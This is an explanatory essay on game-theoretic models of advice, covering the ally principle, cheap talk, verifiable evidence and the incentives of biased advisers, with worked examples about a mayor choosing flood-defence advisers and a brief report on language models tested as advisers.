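# Why decision-makers can benefit from advisers biased against them

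## The ally principle and the kinds of bias an adviser can have

A mayor has a fund of 10 million to divide between flood defences and the city's other needs. She cannot judge the flood risk herself, but she can ask one of two engineers who can. The first weighs flood damage against parks and schools just as she does. The second would spend a million more on defences than she would, whatever the risk. Which engineer should she ask?

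Under the ally principle, the standard answer in economics and political science, a decision-maker does best to consult, or delegate to, whoever shares her preferences most closely, so the mayor should ask the first engineer. The principle holds in many settings, but in others a decision-maker learns more from an adviser with opposed or skewed aims, or with beliefs she thinks mistaken, than from an ally or a neutral expert. The question is what distinguishes these settings.

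The right decision depends on some unknown fact, which economists call the state; here it is the flood risk. Suppose an adviser wants the same decision as the decision-maker in every state, starts from the same beliefs, and gets his information free. Then he wants her to choose what she would choose if she knew what he knows, so he has nothing to gain by distorting or withholding it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT teaching notes, covers the two extremes. With common interests, full honesty is a stable arrangement. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk is worthless to her, since any message that helped her would hurt him.

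Much of the formal work on the principle comes from political science, where the decision-maker is a legislature and the expert is an agency to which it delegates some of its power. According to Jo's *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (2010), Bendor, Glazer and Hammond found in a broad 2001 analysis of delegation that the legislature picks the ideologically closest agent when the candidates know all the relevant facts and differ only in their politics. The result fails if some candidates are more capable than others, or if the candidates are unsure of the facts. Jo also separates the choice of agent from how much freedom the agent gets. In a 2004 model by Huber and McCarty, a legislature facing low-capacity agencies gives more discretion to the more ideologically distant one, but would still prefer the closer one.

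Jo's own exception concerns agencies in which a subordinate sets a policy and his boss can change it with some effort. The subordinate moves the policy towards his own view, but only so far that the boss does not bother to overrule him. A legislature that foresees this does better with a boss whose views lie somewhat to the other side of its own from the subordinate's, so that the two biases cancel. The field evidence on the ally principle is mixed. It is also indirect, because nobody has a good measure of what agencies want, so researchers mostly compare periods when one party holds both the legislature and the executive with periods of divided government. By Jo's account, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) found less delegation in the US Congress under divided government, as the principle predicts, while Volden (2002) found no such link in state welfare programmes.

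### The Crawford–Sobel model

To work out how much a decision-maker loses by asking someone who is not quite an ally, most economists start from the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser who knows the state sends a message to the decision-maker, who reads it and decides. This is cheap talk, meaning that messages have no direct effect on either person's losses and she cannot check them. In the standard numerical version, the state x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If she takes decision a, she loses (a − x)² and he loses (a − x − b)², so the best decision is x for her and x + b for him. She knows his bias, b. For the mayor, x is the share of the fund that ought to go on flood defences, and the second engineer has b = 0.1.

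In this model, the adviser's reports cannot reveal the exact state in equilibrium. Suppose the decision-maker believed every number he gave her. If the true state were 0.4, he would say 0.5 and get what he wanted. She knows his bias, so she might subtract 0.1 from whatever he says, but then he would say 0.6. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) shows that any code that let her work out the exact state would give him a reason to send the message for a state that is higher by b.

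Coarse messages can remain credible because they don't let the engineer exaggerate slightly. If he can only say "low" or "high" and sees a state well inside the low range, saying "high" would push the decision past his own target. The decision-maker responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of the range it describes. The code is stable if an engineer whose state falls exactly on a boundary is indifferent between the messages on either side, which happens when his favourite decision, b above the boundary, lies halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it.

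The rule limits how many messages there can be. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, and this sum has to equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Her expected loss with N messages is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if he divided the line into N equal parts. The second is the extra loss from the parts being unequal.

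Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work through the case b = 0.1. Two messages pass the test (0.4 is less than 1) and three do not (1.2 is more). The adviser reports whether the state is below or above 0.3, the decision-maker chooses 0.15 or 0.65 accordingly, and her expected loss is 37/1200, or about 0.031. The "low" message covers a much narrower range than the "high" one, so the surprising recommendation, which goes against his known bias, is also more precise. With b = 0.05, three messages pass the test, with breaks at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the loss falls to about 0.016. Once b reaches 0.25, even two messages fail. He conveys nothing, so she always chooses 0.5 and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, the same as with no adviser.

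| Bias b | Messages | Breaks between intervals | Her loss if she listens | Her loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact report | none needed | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0.063 |

If we take the square roots of the squared losses and scale them to the fund of 10 million, the mayor's typical error is about 2.9 million without advice, 1.8 million with the engineer who wants a million too much, and 1.3 million with one who wants half a million too much.

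Communication is coarse even without squared losses and a uniform distribution. Sobel (2007) gives the general argument in *Cheap Talk*. For any two decisions that the adviser's messages can bring about, there is a state in which he is indifferent between them. His ideal decision in that state lies between the two, and so does the decision-maker's, because lower states lead to the lower decision and higher states to the higher one. If their ideals are always at least some fixed distance apart, then so are the two decisions, and only a limited number of such decisions fit on the line. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

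The numbers above follow a convention in assuming that the adviser and decision-maker settle on the code with the most messages. It is also always an equilibrium for him to babble and her to ignore him, because neither can gain by changing behaviour alone. Both prefer the code with the most messages. In the quadratic case, as Wolitzky notes, his expected loss is hers plus b², so more informative messages help them equally.

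On that convention her loss rises steadily with b, and is roughly b/3 while b is small, as the ally principle predicts. The principle also holds if she lets the adviser decide. He then picks x + b every time, and she loses b². Ottaviani shows that in this example she loses less by delegating than by listening whenever his advice conveys anything, and less than by making her own uninformed guess until b is about 0.29. She does better still if she lets him choose but forbids any decision above 1 − b, which reduces her loss to b² − 4b³/3. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reaches the similar but more general conclusion that she prefers delegating to consulting as long as the conflict is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. But in the uniform example each of these losses grows with b, so she would still choose a less biased adviser, whether to inform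 her or to decide for her.

Even here, the result does not hold perfectly when the states are separate steps rather than a continuous line. In Wolitzky's example the state can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. An adviser with a bias of 3/16 who sees state 0 would claim ¼, since that misses his target by 1/16 and honesty misses it by 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, he reports exactly, because claiming the next state up would overshoot his target by more than the truth falls short of it. Over that range, a bit more bias does not hurt her. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find that the ally principle can fail for small changes in bias when she delegates and his bias is intermediate. As the number of states grows, the best rules for delegation approach those of the continuous case.

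Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested whether advisers behave this way by giving the role to eight language models. They told each model the state, its bias and its payoff, and collected 39,569 messages. At the four biases they used, which ran from 0.01 to 0.12, the theory allows at most seven, four, three and two distinct messages. The models were typically more precise than this. They announced the state plus their own bias, so anyone who knows the bias can recover the state. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full disclosure), the messages averaged about 0.82 at b = 0.12, against a predicted 0.18, excluding one model that often broke the required format. Informativeness fell as the bias rose, as the theory predicts, but by less than predicted.

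That is weaker evidence against Crawford and Sobel than it looks. The decision-maker in this experiment was a statistical program that learned to translate the advisers' messages back into states, and so learned to remove the exaggeration. With such a listener, the adviser would have done worse using the coarse code than it did by being open. Hasani Balyani and colleagues make the same point, and add that their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the adviser.

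### Cheap talk and verifiable evidence

In the models so far, the adviser can say anything. In a second family of models, information is verifiable, so the adviser can withhold it but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this family to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, give the example of a technology firm that wants the best programmer and a hiring committee that prefers candidates with social skills. The firm can demand a certificate for every claim about coding ability, and the committee can hide certificates but not forge them. If the firm had to take the committee's word, and the committee's tastes were unrelated to coding ability, the firm would do no better than choosing at random. With certificates and two candidates, the firm's best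 rule is to keep one candidate always eligible and make the other eligible only if their certified skill meets a threshold. The committee then picks whichever eligible candidate it prefers. The threshold falls as the committee's tastes move closer to the firm's, so the ally principle here applies to how much leeway the firm gives the committee.

Evidence can also make bias harmless. Suppose the mayor's engineer wants 3 million more than she does. By the test above, she learns nothing from his word alone. But suppose he also has a survey proving that the right share is no lower than its true value. If the survey supports the highest possible share, he will show it. She would therefore infer from silence that the share is lower, so an engineer with the next highest figure would want to show his survey too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower figure until every state is revealed. Sobel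 calls this unraveling in his notes. It works only if she knows that he has a survey. If he might have found nothing, she can't tell why he is silent, so he can conceal a low figure.

### Three things "biased against her" can mean

In Crawford and Sobel's model, bias means that the adviser prefers different decisions from the decision-maker. In ordinary speech, the word covers at least two other kinds of bias, and an adviser can have one kind without the others.

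Suppose the mayor must now decide whether to build a flood barrier. She thinks the barrier is worth the money if the chance of a major flood is above 30 per cent. Her own estimate is 20 per cent, so her default, the choice she would make without advice, is not to build.

A contractor wants the barrier even if he and the decision-maker both know that no flood is coming, so he has a preference bias. A hydrologist weighs the costs and the damage exactly as she does but puts the chance of a flood at 50 per cent, which is higher than her estimate. They would agree on what to do if they both knew whether the flood was coming. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, call this a difference of opinion. Both men are contrarians because they lean against her default, which is not to build. A budget officer who opposes the barrier in all circumstances also has a preference bias, but he is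 a conformist because his bias favours her default.

Now suppose she had started at 40 per cent, so that her default would be to build. The contractor has the same interests as before, but he is now the conformist and the budget officer is the contrarian. The hydrologist still disagrees with her about the odds, but without further information they would make the same decision.

Their disagreement still matters once new evidence arrives. Suppose the hydrologist receives a reassuring survey, one that is twice as likely if no flood is coming as if one is. It lowers his estimate of the chance of a flood from 50 per cent to 33, so he still wants the barrier built. It would lower hers from 40 per cent to 25, and she would decide against building it, so he has a reason to keep the survey to himself. If the survey had been conclusive, they would have agreed. This is why, in *Opinions as Incentives*,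 a decision-maker strictly prefers a like-minded adviser if his effort is fixed and his information is less than perfect, so the ally principle applies to beliefs as well as preferences.

### What the ally principle takes for granted

All of these arguments for the ally share some assumptions, and if one fails, it is no longer obvious whom the mayor should ask. They assume that information is free, meaning that the engineer already knows the flood risk or can easily learn it, so it does not matter which adviser would work harder to find out. They assume that the mayor has only one adviser and cannot compare his advice with anyone else's. They assume that she is the only person who needs convincing, so no council or electorate must also accept the decision. They also assume that she knows the direction and size of his bias. If she could not tell whether her engineer wanted a million too much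 or a million too little, she would not know which way to correct his advice.

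## An adviser who recommends against his own leaning

Suppose the mayor does know which way her adviser leans. He has backed almost every flood barrier anyone has proposed, but he tells her to reject this one. His advice should move her more than the same advice from a neutral engineer, because he would need stronger evidence against the barrier before giving it.

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, built a model of political advice around this idea. His decision-maker has two options, such as adopting or rejecting a proposal, whereas the mayor chose a point on a line when she divided her fund. She already leans towards one option. Her advisers know more than she does, but they can be wrong, and they differ in how favourably they view the proposal. They do not scheme, but an adviser's recommendation depends on his leaning as well as on what he has found, and she knows his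 leaning. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, later applied the idea to foreign policy.

### The arithmetic of a surprise

The decision-maker starts with odds that the proposal is good, meaning the chance that it is good divided by the chance that it is bad. When she hears a recommendation, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability that this adviser would say it about a good proposal divided by the probability that he would say it about a bad one. The further this ratio is from 1, the more the recommendation changes her odds. An adviser who favours adoption says "adopt" about nearly all good proposals and many bad ones, so his "adopt" has a ratio not far from 1. He hardly ever says "reject" about a good proposal, so his "reject" has a ratio close to 0.

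Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thinks the proposal is good with probability 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. The two kinds of mistake are equally bad for her, so she adopts the proposal whenever that probability is above 0.5, which makes adoption her default. She can consult one of three advisers.

A neutral adviser says "adopt" with probability 0.7 if the proposal is good and 0.3 if it is bad. His "reject" multiplies the decision-maker's odds that the proposal is good by 0.3/0.7, which lowers her probability from 0.75 to 0.56. She still adopts, so he never changes her choice. An enthusiast says "adopt" with probability 0.95 if the proposal is good and 0.6 if it is bad. His "reject" multiplies her odds by 0.05/0.4, or one eighth, which lowers her probability to 0.27, and she rejects. A sceptic says "adopt" with probability 0.4 if the proposal is good and 0.05 if it is bad. She expects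 him to say "reject", and when he does, her probability falls only to 0.65 and she still adopts.

| Adviser | "Adopt" if good | "Adopt" if bad | Her belief after "adopt" | Her belief after "reject" | Chance she is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Enthusiast | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Sceptic | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Without advice, she would adopt the proposal and be right 75 per cent of the time. Only the enthusiast's advice improves on that. Out of 100 such proposals, he stops 10 of the 25 bad ones and about 4 of the 75 good ones. The neutral adviser would stop 17 or 18 bad ones but also 22 or 23 good ones, so she does better to ignore him.

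The sceptic's "adopt" is as surprising as the enthusiast's "reject". It multiplies her odds by eight and raises her probability to 0.96. But it has no value to her, because she was going to adopt anyway, and even a surprising recommendation is valuable only if it can change what she does.

### The useful bias is towards her own default

In this example, the surprise argument gives the decision-maker a reason to prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one only if the bias favours what she would do anyway. People often cite the argument as a reason to listen to opponents, but here a contrarian adviser is useless to her.

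Calvert understood his result the same way. In his abstract, he concludes that under reasonable circumstances a rational decision-maker should engage in "selective exposure" or "bolstering", meaning she should seek out sources that share her leaning. He adds that this holds even if biased advice is no cheaper and has no value in itself. Later authors restate his result similarly. *The Politics of Attention* (2018), for instance, describes it as the finding that biased voters may gain most from biased experts.

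*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) gives the clearest account of why a decision-maker might want an adviser who shares her leaning. A report is worth having only if she will act on it. If she adopts when the adviser says "adopt" and rejects when he says "reject", she is in effect letting him decide. She therefore wants an adviser who would choose as she would if she could see the evidence herself. Since she starts out in favour of adopting, she would reject only on strong evidence against it, and so would an adviser who leans her way.

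How biased the adviser should be depends on how strongly the decision-maker already leans. With the same three advisers and a prior of 0.5, she would be right 70 per cent of the time with the neutral one and 67.5 per cent with either of the others, so the enthusiast is not simply a better judge. The neutral adviser is the best of the three when her prior is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Between about 0.55 and 0.89, she does best with the enthusiast. Above 0.89, no single recommendation from any of them would change her mind.

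Calvert's adviser does not choose his words to influence her, but the result survives if he does. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, rebuilt the model as a game of cheap talk. The decision-maker gets 0 from the status quo and h + z from a project, where h is her known leaning and z is equally likely to be anything between −t and t. The adviser knows z and would get a + z, so he recommends the project whenever a + z is positive. If she follows him, her expected payoff works out at

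[(h + t)² − (a − h)²]/4t,

which is highest when a = h. Take t = 1 and h = 0.4. Without advice she undertakes the project and expects 0.4. An adviser with her own leaning raises this to 0.49, and a neutral one, with a = 0, to 0.45. She ignores the objections of anyone whose leaning is below −0.2. The best adviser is her ally, exactly as the ally principle predicts. Calvert's result counts against the neutral expert, and leaves the ally where he was.

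Diplomats face the same problem when they urge one side in a conflict to give way. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) compares two attempts. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri did not believe it. Haig admitted that he sympathized with the British, so he would have wanted Argentina to withdraw whether or not Britain was bluffing. In June 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic. The Russians had told Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Russia sided with Serbia, so it had no reason to urge a needless concession. Kydd shows that a mediator who cares only about peace is no more credible than a hostile one, because he wants each side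 to think that the other will fight.

Two cases can illustrate this argument but are too few to test it well. NATO had also been bombing Serbia for weeks when Milosevic gave in. Kydd cites a rival account by Stigler, in which Russia had stopped siding with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.

### High standards and slanted reports

An adviser who recommends against his bias is not always more informative than a neutral one. Suppose the enthusiast runs the same test as the neutral adviser, one that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, but reports half of the unfavourable results as favourable. He then says "reject" half as often as the neutral adviser does, for both good and bad proposals. The ratio is still 0.3/0.7, so his "reject" is no more informative than the neutral adviser's and still leaves her at 0.56.

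Gentzkow and colleagues call this kind of bias distortion, and contrast it with filtering, in which a source compresses rich evidence into a short report. The surprise argument depends on filtering. The enthusiast must sum up a file of evidence, some of it weak and some strong, in one word. A neutral adviser says "reject" even when the file points only slightly against the proposal, while the enthusiast says it only when the file is damning. If the decision-maker could read the file herself, the enthusiast's bias would not help her.

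Gentzkow and colleagues model the file as a single number drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves. If a neutral adviser reading this number is right 70 per cent of the time, an enthusiast reading it who endorses 95 per cent of good proposals will also endorse about 72 per cent of bad ones. With the enthusiast's advice, the decision-maker would be right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent with the neutral adviser's. The table gives 81 per cent because it assumes an enthusiast who is somewhat better at telling good proposals from bad. Part of his advantage there therefore comes from skill, and the rest from his lower threshold for endorsing proposals.

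### When an opponent is still the one to ask

A political opponent may lean the same way as the decision-maker on a particular question. If her belief is still 0.75 but adopting a bad proposal would be nine times as bad for her as missing a good one, she adopts only above 0.9, so her default is to reject. A recommendation to adopt raises her belief to 0.83 if it comes from the enthusiast, 0.88 if it comes from the neutral adviser and 0.96 if it comes from the sceptic, so only the sceptic can persuade her to adopt. For this reason, a mayor who usually spends freely but has run out of money might ask the opposition councillor most reluctant to spend whether to build a flood barrier. They may disagree about almost everything else, but this year his bias favours her default, so she should build the barrier if even he recommends it.

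An adviser who leans against the decision-maker's default can make up for it by being more reliable. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, calculate how much more reliable he must be, as the basis for a laboratory experiment. She chooses between a conformist, who favours her default, and a contrarian, who favours the alternative. Each tells the truth when informed and otherwise names his favourite answer. If she thinks her default is right with probability π, she should choose the contrarian only if his chance of misleading her when it is right is less than (1 − π)/π times the conformist's chance of misleading her when it is wrong. Suppose her default is to approve proposals, and she thinks 75 per cent of them are good. The ratio is then one third, so if the conformist endorses 60 per cent of bad proposals, the contrarian must reject fewer than 20 per cent of good ones,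 because good ones are three times as common.

A leader may also have to weigh loyalty against knowledge. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) consider a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. If she starts with both and the informed adviser's bias grows, she may first drop the ally, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. She switches to the ally only if the bias grows further.

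Montanari and Nunnari's threshold is also the point at which the two sources make mistakes equally often overall, so a decision-maker who can ask only one is indifferent between them. If she can ask several sources, the direction of their bias matters. Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz (2020), in *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent*, show that if independent sources have fixed overall error rates, she generally does best when all of them are as biased as possible against the more likely answer. Suppose again that the prior is 0.75, and that every source is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Extreme sceptics never endorse a bad proposal, and reject about 27 per cent of good ones. If she asks two of them and rejects only when both say "reject", she is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. She is wrong 12 per cent of the time with two neutral sources, and 16 per cent with two extreme enthusiasts, who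 never reject a good proposal.

The comparison favours the sceptics because bad proposals are rare. An extreme enthusiast can be wrong 20 per cent of the time overall only if he endorses 80 per cent of the bad ones, which makes him very poor at detecting them. The result also requires independent sources. If the second sceptic copies the first, the decision-maker is again wrong 20 per cent of the time.

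The chance to ask again can also change whom she should ask first. In Che and Mierendorff's model in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018), each source speaks against its own bias only when it has proof, which it finds with probability 0.85 if it exists. Suppose she thinks the proposal is good with probability 0.7. If she can ask only once, she should ask the enthusiast. She then adopts the proposal unless he proves it bad, and is right 95.5 per cent of the time. If she asks the sceptic, she rejects it unless he proves it good, and is right only 89.5 per cent of the time. Che and Mierendorff say the sceptic gives her the wrong default.

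If she can consult up to twice, and each consultation reduces her payoff by one sixteenth of the difference between a right and a wrong decision, she should start with the sceptic. About 60 per cent of the time, he proves the proposal good and she can stop. Otherwise her belief that the proposal is good falls to 0.26, which is uncertain enough to make a second consultation worthwhile. She consults 1.4 times on average, and her chance of a mistake falls to 1.6 per cent. If she had started with the enthusiast and he had found nothing, she would have been too confident for a second consultation to be worthwhile. Under these assumptions, the sceptic is the better first choice for priors between 0.27 and 0.73. Outside that range, if she asks anyone, she still asks the adviser who leans her way.

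All of this assumes that she can decide alone. Letterie and Swank also consider a project that needs the approval of a parliament whose median member is against it. With t = 1 and h = 0.4 as before, suppose she knows only that this member's leaning is between −0.8 and −0.2. An endorsement from her ally would win the vote one time in six, and her expected payoff would be 0.08. By their formula, her best choice is an adviser with a leaning of about −0.34, whose objections she would ignore if the decision were hers alone. He endorses the project much less often than her ally, but his endorsement wins the vote 79 per cent of the time, and her expected payoff rises to 0.28.

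### How mistaken beliefs survive

A decision-maker who chooses her sources in Calvert's way will mostly hear that she is right. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, examines how this affects beliefs over time. Someone with a strong prior needs strong evidence to change her mind, so she has little use for an adviser who recommends the alternative readily. She prefers like-minded advisers, whose coarse advice is likely to reinforce what she already believes. The views of people who start out disagreeing can therefore diverge further, even though each person chooses sensibly. Learning takes longer, and if information is costly, the bias can become permanent.

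In the earlier example, suppose the proposal is bad and the decision-maker, who starts with a belief of 0.75 that it is good, consults one independent enthusiast after another. Three "adopt" recommendations raise her belief to 0.83, then 0.88, then 0.92. Even a "reject" from the next enthusiast would then leave her above 0.5. If consultations cost anything and she weighs them one at a time, she stops asking and adopts. Since an enthusiast endorses 60 per cent of bad proposals, she will hear three endorsements in a row about 22 per cent of the time.

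She has not misread anything. She expects an enthusiast to confirm her view 86 per cent of the time, moving her slightly, and to surprise her 14 per cent of the time, moving her a lot. These shifts are in opposite directions and cancel out on average. If advice were free and she kept asking, she would eventually learn the truth, but she goes wrong because she has good reason to stop asking before then.

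A decision-maker can prefer sources close to her prior view even if she doesn't enjoy agreement. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026), this preference follows from minimising the chance of error. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) has a similar result for listeners who choose whether to hear a persuader. They listen only when they expect to gain from it, but his audience is still skewed towards people already inclined to believe him. An echo chamber is therefore weak evidence that the people in it are irrational.

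In Che and Mierendorff's model, if news is easy enough to get, voters who start out moderate first choose outlets that lean against them, grow less sure of their views, and go on to learn the truth. Voters who start out more committed choose outlets on their own side. Some of them come across proof that they were wrong, but the rest grow more confident until they stop looking, which can happen while they are still wrong.

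How much harm this does depends on why people lean as they do. If they have different preferences, Gentzkow and colleagues find that everyone gains from a source that suits them. If they have different priors, at least some of them are mistaken. In that case, more people consult a source when one leans their way, but that source is wrong more often than a neutral one would be.

If only half of all proposals are good but the decision-maker still believes that 75 per cent are, she is right 67.5 per cent of the time with the enthusiast's help. She could reach 70 per cent by following the neutral adviser, but at her prior she would ignore him, adopt everything and be right half the time. The like-minded adviser therefore helps someone whose prior is moderately wrong. If only a quarter of proposals are good, she is right 54 per cent of the time with the enthusiast and could reach 81 per cent by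 following the sceptic. But she would ignore the sceptic too and be right only 25 per cent of the time, so replacing the enthusiast with him would make things worse.

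## An adviser who must work to find the answer

Calvert's advisers already have their evidence when the decision-maker asks for it, but often someone must first gather it. If the mayor wants to know how high to build a flood wall, an adviser must survey the river and go through the old flood records, and she can't easily tell whether he spent a month on it or an afternoon. An adviser who disagrees with her may then be more useful than an ally, because he may work harder.

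*Opinions as Incentives*, by Che and Kartik, makes the main argument for this. In their model, the state is a number, such as the best height for the wall, in metres above or below the mayor's own best guess. Her prior is a bell curve centred on 0. The adviser's prior has the same spread but is centred on μ, so a hydrologist with μ = 0.5 expects the best wall to be half a metre higher than she does. Each knows the other's prior but keeps their own. They differ only in opinion, so both lose (a − ω)² if the wall's height is a and the best height turns out to be ω.

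The adviser chooses how hard to look. His effort is the probability p that he finds a signal, and it lowers his payoff by c(p), which rises more and more steeply with p. The mayor cannot observe his effort or pay him for it. If he succeeds, he gets a signal s, equal to the true state plus a random error. Before the mayor decides, he can show her the signal or hide it and say that he found nothing, but he cannot fake it.

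Anyone who sees the reading forms a new best guess, which is a weighted average of the reading and their old guess. The weight on the reading, ρ, is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. The mayor would therefore build at ρs, while the adviser would want ρs + (1 − ρ)μ, so a reading reduces their disagreement from μ to (1 − ρ)μ.

The examples below use a prior variance of 0.5, an error variance of 1 and a cost of p²/(1 − p). The two variances make ρ one third, so a disagreement of half a metre falls to a third of a metre once both have seen a reading.

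### If effort is fixed, the ally is best

The remaining disagreement gives the hydrologist a reason to hide some readings. If he shows her a reading of s, she builds at s/3, but he wants s/3 + 1/3. If he says nothing, she stays close to her own guess. He therefore hides moderately low readings. He shows her the high ones, and also the very low ones, because after a very low reading even he would think her default wall too high. In the example, he hides readings between about 0.1 and 2.1 metres below her guess, which by her estimate make up 44 per cent of the readings he might find.

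A like-minded adviser, with μ = 0, hides nothing, so he is the best choice if effort is fixed. Suppose he and the hydrologist each find a reading one time in ten. Without advice, the mayor's expected loss is 0.5. The like-minded adviser reduces it by 0.017 and the hydrologist by 0.012.

### Two reasons to work harder

Suppose first that the adviser chooses how hard to work, and that the mayor sees whatever he finds. A reading helps a like-minded adviser only by reducing uncertainty. It lowers his expected loss from 0.5 to 0.333, a gain of 0.167.

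The hydrologist gains the same 0.167 and something more. Without a reading, the mayor builds at a height that he thinks is μ too low, which adds μ² to his expected loss. With a reading, the gap is only (1 − ρ)μ. His extra gain is

μ² − ((1 − ρ)μ)²,

which is 0.25 − 0.111, or 0.139, when μ = 0.5. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive. It raises his total gain from a reading to 0.306.

He increases his effort until the cost of a little more equals this gain. With the cost function here, that means

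p = 1 − 1/√(1 + gain).

The like-minded adviser finds a reading about 7.4 per cent of the time, and the hydrologist 12.5 per cent.

The hydrologist expects to persuade the mayor because he thinks readings will average 0.5, which would lead her to build a sixth of a metre higher on average. She expects readings to average 0, so she expects her own estimate to stay the same on average and the hydrologist's to move towards hers. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove more generally that each side expects evidence to bring the other's estimate closer to its own prior, and expects better evidence to bring it closer still. The theorem requires that higher signals point to higher states, and that one person's prior leans consistently towards higher states than the other's. These conditions always hold when there are only two states.

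So the mayor thinks the hydrologist works hard because he is wrong about what he will find. His expectations don't harm her, because they don't affect the reading.

The hydrologist has a second motive when he can hide readings again. The mayor knows that he hides low ones, so when he says he found nothing, she suspects that he may have found a low reading. She then builds to a height a₀, slightly below her own best guess, where a₀ is negative when μ is positive. He already thought her default was too low, so his loss from reporting nothing is now (μ − a₀)² instead of μ². The difference, a₀² − 2a₀μ, gives him a further reason to find something he can show her. Che and Kartik call this motive avoiding prejudice, although her suspicion is rational.

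This motive is small in the example. She lowers the wall by about 2 centimetres, which adds 0.019 to his gain from a reading. Being able to hide the readings he dislikes adds another 0.022. With both incentives, he finds a reading 13.8 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the like-minded adviser.

| Difference of opinion μ | Chance he finds a reading | Share of readings he would hide, by her estimate | Reduction in her expected loss |
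|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4% | 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 44% | 0.017 |
| 1 | 26.7% | 45% | 0.025 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 39% | 0.050 |

### Why some disagreement always beats none

The table uses one set of numbers, but Che and Kartik prove that the mayor does better with an adviser who disagrees with her slightly than with one who agrees completely, however noisy the signal. This is because, as the disagreement gets smaller, the harm from hidden readings shrinks faster than the adviser's motive to persuade her.

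The adviser hides a range of readings 2(1 − ρ)μ/ρ wide, which is proportional to the disagreement μ. Hiding one of them shifts her decision by at most 2(1 − ρ)μ, and her loss is the square of that shift. For small disagreements, her total loss from hidden readings is therefore roughly proportional to μ³, while the persuasion motive is proportional to μ². If the disagreement halves, the persuasion motive falls to a quarter and the loss from hiding falls to about an eighth. In the example, her benefit from the extra effort is about seven times her loss from hiding at μ = 0.1, and less than twice that loss at μ = 0.5.

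This shows that she wants some disagreement, but not how much. In the example, more disagreement helps her at least up to two metres, and if she sees everything the adviser finds, she should choose the most extreme adviser available. Che and Kartik give some reasons to choose a less extreme one. If she tends to dismiss evidence that doesn't fit her views, an adviser with very different views expects her to ignore him, and works less. The same happens if she is unsure of his competence, because she may take a surprising reading as a sign that he is bad at his job.

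An adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker may also want more pay, since he works harder and dislikes more of her decisions. Some disagreement is still worth the extra pay if she cares more about the decision than her advisers do, or if an adviser who turns down the job expects her to hire someone closer to her own view.

Adding advisers can weaken the incentive to investigate. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) describes a 2017 result by Kartik, Lee and Suen in which a decision-maker may prefer one biased expert to several, because each expert in a group relies on the others to do the research.

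There is little direct evidence that disagreement has this effect outside the model. Che and Kartik point to Galileo, who devised his argument about a smoothly moving ship to win over people who were sure the Earth stood still. They also report a simple regression in which the US Supreme Court's majority opinions are longer when more justices dissent. That fits the theory, but longer opinions are not necessarily better researched, and divisive cases may need more explanation.

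### A preference bias gives him nothing to prove

So far the adviser has wanted the same wall as the mayor in every state. Now suppose the mayor asks a contractor who shares her prior but wants the wall a third of a metre higher than she does in every state. Once he has a reading, he wants a wall of height s/3 + 1/3, as the hydrologist does, so he has the same reasons to show or hide the reading.

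But he has less reason to look for one, because a pure preference bias gives him no persuasion motive. He expects readings to average 0, as she does, so he does not expect them to bring her any closer to what he wants. With or without a reading, he expects her to build, on average, a third of a metre too low for him. If she sees everything he finds, his gain from a reading is 0.167, the same as a like-minded adviser's, and it would not change if his bias were ten times as large.

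If the biased adviser can hide readings, he still wants to avoid the decision-maker's suspicion, and this raises his chance of finding a reading from 7.4 to about 9 per cent. The increase doesn't make up for the readings he hides, so he reduces her expected loss by 0.011, compared with 0.012 for the like-minded adviser.

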